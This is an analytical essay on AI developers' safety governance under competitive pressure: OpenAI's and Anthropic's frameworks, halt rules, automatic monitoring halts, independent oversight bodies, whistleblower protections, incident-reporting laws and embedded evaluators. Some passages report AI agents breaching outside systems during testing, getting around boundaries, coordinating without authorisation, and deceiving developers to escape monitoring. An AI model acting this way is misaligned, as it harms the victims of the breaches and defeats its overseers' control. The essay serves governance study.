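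OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected system raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If someone who wants to make a pathogen can get the same help elsewhere, a strict filter may mostly inconvenience legitimate biologists. The argument is sound when the facts support it.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The main problem is that the event that allows the exception also creates the most pressure to use it. Executives who have just lost customers to a rival must judge whether weaker safeguards would be harmless, when they badly want to conclude that they would be.

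Having to announce the change is probably the best protection, because it lets outsiders object. Staying more protective than the rival is easier than it sounds, since almost any filter is better than none. The limit on overall risk should matter more, but OpenAI does not define what counts as a meaningful increase. Suppose a rival's model has raised the chance of a serious attack to 2% a year, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 0.2 percentage points. An executive could call that negligible, but if five developers reasoned the same way and each added as much, the chance would reach 3%.

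A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decision without anyone invoking the clause. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so it could accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI having to announce anything. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

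### Anthropic's narrower promise to delay

Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation. In February 2026 it replaced this with promises that depend on its competitors. Anthropic now commits to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations:

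- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically sped up AI progress. Being able to help a novice make a known pathogen does not qualify a model as highly capable. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against that danger whatever its rivals do, but does not promise a delay.

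Neither promise applies when a careless rival has caught up, which is when an acute crisis is most likely. A developer that believes it has a big lead could stop believing that within a day, and its obligation to delay would end without anyone amending the policy.

Anthropic gives a serious reason, which is that careful developers who pause alone let the least careful set the pace. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and its November decision to delay pretraining suggests it meant this. But a company that has only promised to consider a pause still has to decide during the crisis whether to pause.

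According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought the revision broke Anthropic's commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth much. Tegmark told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives", and argued that the race might not have become so intense if the labs had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is partly unfair, because it had always presented the policy as one it would revise, and it published the new version with its reasons. It also says it made the change before competition had forced the choice it describes, and a calm period is the right time to change a rule. However, the critics are right that the commitment is now weaker, because Anthropic promises only careful thought in a situation where it used to promise a delay.

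Anthropic added a safeguard against casual use of the argument about rivals. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, not just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must also explain how its models and protections compare with competitors'. But it publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so it is unclear how approval would work for a launch that executives want within days.

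### How fast a company can change its rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company can publish the new text on the day it takes effect. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons within 30 days of making a material change to the framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. The public can see the changes, but neither procedure has a waiting period that would outlast a crisis.

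Frequent revision can also make it hard to know what a threshold is. Anthropic changed its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. That is believable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is an honest clarification or a way of moving the limit as the models approach it.

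A notice period would help with both problems. A developer could let stricter rules take effect immediately and make looser ones wait 60 days. Executives could still loosen a rule, but not in time to save a particular launch.

### OpenAI's halt rule in August 2026

The best test so far of a rule written in advance is OpenAI's handling of Astra. Under its framework, once a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. When OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra, it announced stricter controls and said it was pausing activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Work that met them could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing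 development until the right safeguards were in place.

Whether this was a halt depends on how one reads the rule. OpenAI had not yet established that Astra was Critical, and it immediately named several new controls, so it could argue that development under those controls was allowed. But on 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had spent the weeks since the Hugging Face breach defining stronger security requirements and had started to implement them, so it apparently did not have a finished standard ready when it needed one.

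In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework when it had to apply it to Astra. The rule committed the company in advance to stopping something, but executives and safety staff still had to decide under pressure how much to stop and what would justify restarting.

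The rule probably still made a difference. Without it, somebody would have had to persuade executives that Astra was dangerous enough to justify a costly interruption. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after introducing new requirements, and kept some smaller experiments on hold. When it cleared Astra for release, OpenAI argued that its safeguards were sufficient and did not cite rivals' actions as a justification. But OpenAI wrote the new standard, judged that it had met it, and benefited commercially from that judgement.

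### Alerts that stop a test by default

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began writing rules for handling models that misbehave during training or testing. It plans to list the behaviours that staff must escalate and set a response for each level of severity. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause an activity, isolate a system, warn outsiders and approve a restart.

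OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the activity, so an agent could keep going for about an hour before anyone stops it. OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test if nobody answered the alert within a short time.

In November OpenAI described its newer safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

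An automatic halt works even when nobody acts. Knight Capital's router kept trading after the account passed its limit because nothing stopped it automatically. With an automatic halt, an engineer who sleeps through an alert causes a delay rather than a breach.

It would not have helped on 27 June, though, when OpenAI's on-call staff answered the alert and let the test run. A rule that tests must pause when agents coordinate without authorisation might have stopped the test, and a clear rule about restarts might have mattered even more in July.

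Teams under pressure can weaken these rules by changing the monitoring settings. Suppose the monitor raises 20 false alarms a week and each one stops a test for an hour. A team with a launch date will ask for a less sensitive monitor, and the engineers who adjust it may not think they are changing a safety rule. The company could prevent this by requiring the same approval to change the sensitivity as to change the written rule.

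A rival's release doesn't activate any of these triggers. They protect against a misbehaving model, but they don't stop an executive from cutting short a biology study.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait alongside its pretraining delay. During the wait, staff will not use a new frontier model for research on making AI models more capable. Such a model could speed up the development of its successor, so the wait gives staff time to study the model first.

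The rule is unusually simple, and managers can work out its effect on research beforehand. If Anthropic produced a new model every 60 days, its capabilities researchers would have to use the previous one for 14 of those days, or about 23% of the time. They would also know when the wait would end. These features should make the rule easier to keep under pressure than an open-ended halt, which could last for months.

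However, the 14-day wait guarantees time for testing but ends whatever the tests show, even if nobody has found out whether the model is dangerous. Staff could also disagree about what counts as capabilities research, for instance if an engineer uses the new model to improve training software for a safety project. Outsiders can't see how researchers use an internal model, and because the rule is an experiment, Anthropic can end it without breaking a commitment. The rule will first come under serious pressure when a rival releases a better model during the 14 days.

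### When a fixed rule misfires

People can write rules only for dangers they can foresee. OpenAI's halt rule did not prevent the Hugging Face breach, partly because the rule applied to models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, only as High. The other model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, while the company's framework mostly concerned models it planned to deploy. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it needs an approach beyond the framework.

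A fixed rule can also make a new danger worse. When Anthropic stopped its cyberattack tests after its own breaches, a seemingly cautious rule requiring a finished test before every launch would have made it resume the tests or hold back its models indefinitely. Threat-rigidity theory describes this kind of harm, which comes from following familiar procedures when circumstances have changed.

Anthropic has found problems with fixed rules outside crises too. Its early policy required a full assessment of its models every three months, which it says pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It extended the interval to six months in 2024. It has also stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. Both explanations are plausible, though a company has an interest in finding its own rules too strict.

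These objections are strongest against rules that tell staff to do something specific, such as run a particular test, because that action can cause harm if it has become dangerous. A rule that forbids a launch until the company understands a risk usually loses the company only time and money if it turns out to be unnecessary. The delay can still do harm, for example if the model would have helped defenders find security flaws, but a company can recover from an unnecessary delay more easily than from an attack its model made possible. It therefore makes sense to set the default, who may depart from it and how long a change takes in advance, and to leave the methods to whoever is dealing with the crisis.

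### The four-week case under two rules

Suppose the developer in the four-week case has a firm rule against launching a model until the biologists have finished their study and the safeguards match the result. The rule specifies how many participants and tasks a finished study must include, and loosening it takes 30 days. When the chief executive asks to launch in ten days, the rule prohibits it because the study needs another three weeks. Even if the executives began changing the rule that afternoon, the change would take effect two days after the original launch date.

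The executives can still respond to the rival by hiring more biologists or building safeguards early. Their wish to win back customers would then speed up work that also makes the launch safer.

They might try to avoid the rule by calling the model a minor update. OpenAI applies its framework to incremental updates only when their capabilities have increased unexpectedly, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The developer should therefore settle which rules cover the model before a rival gives anyone a reason to argue about it. The firm rule could also delay a model that is nearly identical to a predecessor that easily passed the same study, in which case the company may lose 18 days of sales for very little gain in safety.

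Now suppose the rule has an exception, like OpenAI's, that lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released an equally dangerous model with less protection. The rival's model is stronger overall, but that doesn't show that it helps novices make pathogens or that its safeguards are poor. The best evidence would come from running the same biology study on the rival's model, which would probably take at least three weeks. The company would also have to finish studying its own model before it could compare the two.

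If the executives apply the exception honestly, it cannot justify a launch in ten days. To meet that date, they would have to lower the standard of proof in the week when they most wanted to launch, accepting evidence such as the rival's test scores and a few successful attempts to get past its filters.

A better rule might let this company launch before a study was complete, but only with the safeguards that the study's worst plausible result would require, no matter how good the rival's model was.

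## Whether independent bodies and protected dissent hold under pressure

A rule written in advance needs somebody to enforce it. At most AI developers, the executives who want to launch a model also decide whether the rules allow the launch. Some other industries use an independent veto, which lets a person or body outside the chain of command, with no responsibility for the schedule, stop a release or an activity. Others protect employees who object, or allow outside inspections. AI developers have adopted versions of all these arrangements, but most of them are weaker than the originals.

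### The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best guess at the cause. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

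The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. During its last maintenance period, the shipyard tested as many as it could with a new ultrasonic method without delaying the vessel. Of the 145 joints it tested, 14% were substandard. The Navy sent the submarine to sea even though, at that rate, more than 400 of its joints would be faulty.

Two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to make sure that a submarine keeps water out and can recover if water gets in. Three headquarters offices, each independent of the others, run it:

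- Programme managers look after cost, schedule and performance, and must meet the safety requirements.
- The technical authority sets those requirements and decides whether to allow an exception.
- The safety and quality assurance office audits everyone who does the work.

A Navy submarine programme manager who is running late can't relax a requirement without asking engineers who gain nothing from an early delivery. Whoever wants to sail has to prove that the submarine is safe, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to delay. The Navy certifies a submarine only if written records show that workers did each job properly, however good their reputation. The certifying official also has to discuss and resolve any dissent first.

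The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. In the 40 years from then until Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, the Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. SUBSAFE doesn't account for the whole difference, because submarines had also improved greatly in many other ways by the 1960s. The Navy also had no commercial competitors, so nobody has tested the programme under the kind of pressure an AI developer faces.

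Independence did not prevent gradual drift. The Navy ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE in 1984, and audits and a series of incidents then raised doubts about the quality of the work. Senior reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The loss of Challenger made the review more urgent, but the Navy had started it two years earlier, without waiting to lose another submarine. The Navy also works harder than most organisations to keep staff attentive, with mandatory annual training on the Thresher disaster that includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

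### NASA's technical authority

NASA knew about all this before it lost Columbia. According to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), a NASA team studied SUBSAFE closely in the second half of 2002 and reported on 20 December. Columbia launched on its last flight less than four weeks later.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical engineering authority for the shuttle that would control the technical requirements and every waiver of them, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. NASA already had safety staff, but the Board found that they had been silent about the foam strikes and so had provided no check on the programme. A company can likewise employ many safety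 researchers without giving anyone the power to refuse a launch.

The reformed system faced a test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because engineers had not fixed some of the foam on the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely in July. The two officials did not take the matter further because the crew could have waited on the space station for a rescue.

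The dissenters therefore could not veto the agency head's decision. But Griffin, unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, had heard the objection from senior people and had to take public responsibility for overruling it. A safety body that can object but not block a decision still protects against objections failing to reach the leader, though it does little to stop a leader who understands the risk and wants to take it.

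### Risk officers in banks

Banks allow something closer to a statistical test, because many went through the same crisis with different risk controls. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), covers 72 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and uses an index to rate the strength and independence of each bank's risk function. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, or if the board's risk committee met often and had experienced members.

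Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's tail risk, meaning its exposure to disaster, by its average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Across the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, 2012) compared US banks' share returns and return on equity during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or somebody else. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no clear relationship with performance or were associated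 with worse results. Independent directors still answer to shareholders, and before the crisis many shareholders wanted banks to take more risk.

Both studies report correlations. A cautious board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, in which case the effect of the board's caution would be wrongly attributed to the officer. Using the previous year's score helps to rule out the possibility that banks strengthened their risk departments only after losing money, but it can't rule out a common cause.

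Applying the results to AI raises two further problems. The studies measured losses to the banks and their shareholders, but most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, so a risk officer who protects shareholders well might not object to launching it. The banks had also bought most of their bad assets in the boom years, so the studies are better evidence about restraint while business is good than about decisions made in the week of a crisis.

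### Training people to challenge and to listen

Crew resource management, a form of teamwork training used by airlines, teaches junior crew to challenge the captain and captains to listen. It does not give the crew a veto over the captain's decisions.

Evaluations of the training give clearer evidence of its effects than accident recordings do. Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined 16 evaluations in *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* and found large effects on participants' attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. Angela O'Dea, O'Connor and Ivan Keogh (2014) combined 20 studies of similar training in acute medical care and found that knowledge improved by 1.05 standard deviations, behaviour by 1.25 and attitudes by only 0.22. The improvement in behaviour would put the average trained person ahead of about 89% of untrained people.

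But O'Dea and her colleagues did not find enough evidence to say whether patients did better or whether the effects lasted. People who have just finished a course also know what the assessors want to see. The training clearly changes what people do when somebody is checking, but it is unclear whether it changes what they do in a real emergency two years later.

An AI developer could adapt this training cheaply by having executives rehearse a launch meeting in which a biologist has worrying results from a half-finished study. The executives would practise asking how worried the biologist is. No published trial seems to have tested such training at an AI developer, so the idea that it would help there is only a reasonable guess.

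### OpenAI's two safety bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power than the Navy's technical authority. The company's leaders appoint its members. Under the April 2025 framework, the group advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but the leaders may decide without its advice, so it cannot hold up a launch by withholding it. There is no public record of the group stopping a release that executives wanted.

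The Safety and Security Committee has much stronger formal powers. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and the board appoints its members. Under the terms of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated, the committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

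The committee is only partly separate from the business. At the time of the restructuring, all the Foundation's directors except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the board of the company that sells the models. Kolter could attend that board's meetings but not vote. Soon afterwards, the Associated Press asked him whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. He declined to say, because its proceedings are confidential.

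A veto can work without anyone using it, since executives may not propose a launch they expect the committee to refuse. But outsiders could not tell such a committee from one that always agrees with the executives. OpenAI could show which kind it has by publishing how many times a year the committee has required a change, without naming the models.

OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is weak evidence about the committee's influence, because *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) mentions neither safety body. According to the article, the company cited concerns from its researchers. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Concerned staff and a receptive executive may have been enough to bring about the delay, but conditions were unusually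 favourable to one. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and executives from the industry were due to meet President Trump the next day.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

The hardest test of a formal power at an AI developer came before OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee. On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's non-profit board used their legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

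Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signers included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. On 21 November Altman and the company agreed that he would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

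The directors' reasons for dismissing Altman are in dispute, so it is unclear whether this was a failed safety veto. According to OpenAI's summary of a review that the law firm WilmerHale conducted for the new board, the directors acted within their authority and dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the dismissal was at least partly about whether the board could oversee safety.

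Either way, nobody needed to change the board's legal powers to defeat it. An AI developer's value lies largely in its staff, and these employees could take it to Microsoft. The board of a company whose main assets were factories would have been in a stronger position.

A veto over one model might hold up better, because a month's delay leaves everyone in their jobs and, in 2026, many OpenAI employees were themselves asking for more caution. Staff would be more likely to revolt if the delay threatened a share sale or let a rival take most of the company's customers, which is also when executives would most want to overrule a veto.

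The directors also contributed to their own defeat. WilmerHale found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. They also told staff very little about their reasons. Threat-rigidity theory predicts that executives under strain will consult few people, and this small group of directors behaved the same way. Independent overseers therefore need outside advice and a prepared plan as much as the managers they oversee.

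### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its trust in 2023 partly to avoid depending on directors chosen by investors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and select their own successors after consulting it. Their main power is to elect directors, and Anthropic planned for the number they elect to grow in stages to a majority of the board.

Anthropic's trust cannot order a halt. It could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that would take far longer than most crises last. It comes closest to a veto when it has to approve a risk report that relies heavily on what rivals are doing. Nobody has reported a case in which the trustees refused, and Anthropic describes its November pretraining delay as the company's own decision.

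Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's investors would therefore have a legal way to overrule the trustees if nearly all of them agreed, whereas OpenAI's investors needed a staff revolt to reverse their board's decision. The provision is defensible, because trustees can also make terrible decisions and somebody has to be able to correct them. But it means that the trust is strongest against a few impatient investors and weakest when the whole company and its owners believe their survival is at stake.

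### Protection for employees who object

A committee can only stop what it hears about. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone who complained. It also lets employees report anonymously and go to a regulator or Congress without telling the company first.

Employees with a safety concern can take it to the company's compliance team, which consults experts and may pass it to senior executives, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. The team tries to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and does not rule on whether the employee is correct. The policy is therefore a sensible remedy when decision-makers are working from too little information, but a weak one when they are knowingly gambling, because the team could properly close the case once it found that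 the right executives knew about the danger and had accepted it.

The policy could also be too slow for an acute crisis. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but those targets appear in the section on misconduct, and the section on safety concerns has none. In the four-week case, the company could launch its model in ten days while the compliance team was still finding experts to consult.

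AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on an earlier version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight. It also found serious gaps. The policy states no way for employees who disagree with the outcome to appeal or to go straight to the Safety and Security Committee, and it doesn't make clear how independent the compliance team is from executives and lawyers.

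Other developers had published less. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. AIWI notes that Anthropic has since published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before raising anything serious internally. This is sound advice because a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, and some federal protections apply only to people who have also gone to a regulator. AIWI cites research finding that over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported inside their organisation. This figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people who report anything do so internally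 first and would make up most of the cases even if external reporting were just as risky.

OpenAI's policy forbids staff from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026), and it treats mishandling restricted data as misconduct. A safety researcher can therefore tell the California attorney general about a worrying test more safely than they can tell an outside evaluator who would understand it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, citing their handling of sensitive information. The dismissals will have made staff more aware of this risk.

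### What the law requires

Legal duties are useful in a crisis because executives can't change them on their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. It may well exclude an agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

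SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, give people who use it monthly updates, and report on the channel to officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, though the company may provide them anyway.

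In the four-week case, a biologist who told the attorney general about the abandoned study would probably be protected if the early results pointed to a real danger of mass casualties. The biologist's claim to protection would be weaker if there were no results yet. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so abandoning the study could itself break the law, but only if the framework required the study.

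New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Unlike California's law, it has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on general employment law.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for other kinds of harm. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, but it protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

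OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the break-in at its Medicare portal, longer than any of these deadlines allows. But the laws require reports to the regulators who enforce them, so a developer could meet every deadline without informing a victim elsewhere.

None of these reporting duties requires a developer to check its safety work before a launch. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The first audits are due in 2028. Auditors will check whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require, not whether a particular model is safe. A developer may also release several models between audits. Annual audits could still catch a slow decline in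 testing that nobody inside has noticed, particularly if auditors compare each year with the first as well as the previous one.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Outside evaluators have usually tested models from a distance and just before launch, when delay is most expensive. By July 2026, some had days instead of weeks to run their tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side".

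An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff. METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one person spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. Altman made a similar promise on 12 September, offering ongoing, employee-like access.

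In mid-November OpenAI announced the first stage in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will look at questions that matter a great deal, such as whether training has rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether OpenAI's tests would notice. But the access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says outright that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its terms are specific enough to show who holds the power:

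- The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, with no payment.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full findings without redactions.

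The last of these terms is the most valuable under pressure, because the one body that can halt a release gets information that does not pass through the executives who want to launch. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally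 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo is allowed to say so.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots", and complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. A frightened biologist would be unlikely to approach an evaluator knowing that OpenAI would hear about it. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Some limits are reasonable because internal messages mix safety discussions with personal information and trade secrets. Mowshowitz criticizes the gap between the promise and the pilots, but points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this.

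The law requires such access in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present. Plant managers cannot send the inspectors away during a crisis. Charnock and colleagues recommend that AI developers host evaluators continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and let evaluators take unresolved concerns to the board and eventually to the government. They also warn that a company that chooses when it is assessed may invite evaluators when it expects good news.

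Evaluators who work permanently inside a developer can come to share its staff's idea of what is normal. Government examiners worked inside the largest American banks before 2008, and several of those banks still needed rescuing. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest having the evaluators' off-site colleagues review the findings, and rotating the on-site evaluators would probably help too.

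### Matching the structure to the failure

These arrangements solve different problems, so a developer that picks the wrong one may gain very little. When a crisis narrows executives' attention and leaves them poorly informed, they need people who can quickly bring them bad news. Training people to challenge decisions and to listen to challenges should help, as should evaluators who already know the company's systems and can start quickly. A veto is much less useful, since the committee that holds it may be as badly informed as the executives.

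Only someone with the power to block a launch can stop executives who know about the danger and are willing to gamble; more information won't. That person's job and pay should not depend on the launch. Among AI developers, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to refuse. It would be a more credible check if its members did not also help run the business, and if the company told staff in advance what a halt would involve, so that they would be less likely to revolt.

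Gradual drift is harder for insiders to see, whether or not they have a veto. The remedy is to have someone compare current practice with the original standard, as SUBSAFE's auditors do and Illinois's may. An evaluator who visits for six weeks can find a weak test, but is unlikely to notice that it was twice as long two years ago unless the company hands over the old records. The office that requests an exception also should not be the one that grants it.

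Because attention fades, duties need to recur on fixed dates whether or not anyone is worried, as the Navy's annual training and California's quarterly reports to directors do. OpenAI's first embedded assessments were a response to the shock of the Hugging Face breach. Transluce's pilot will end in January 2027, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a fuller assessment early that year, but they have not settled the details. If a rival releases a much stronger model before they do, the negotiations will show how much OpenAI still wants outside scrutiny.
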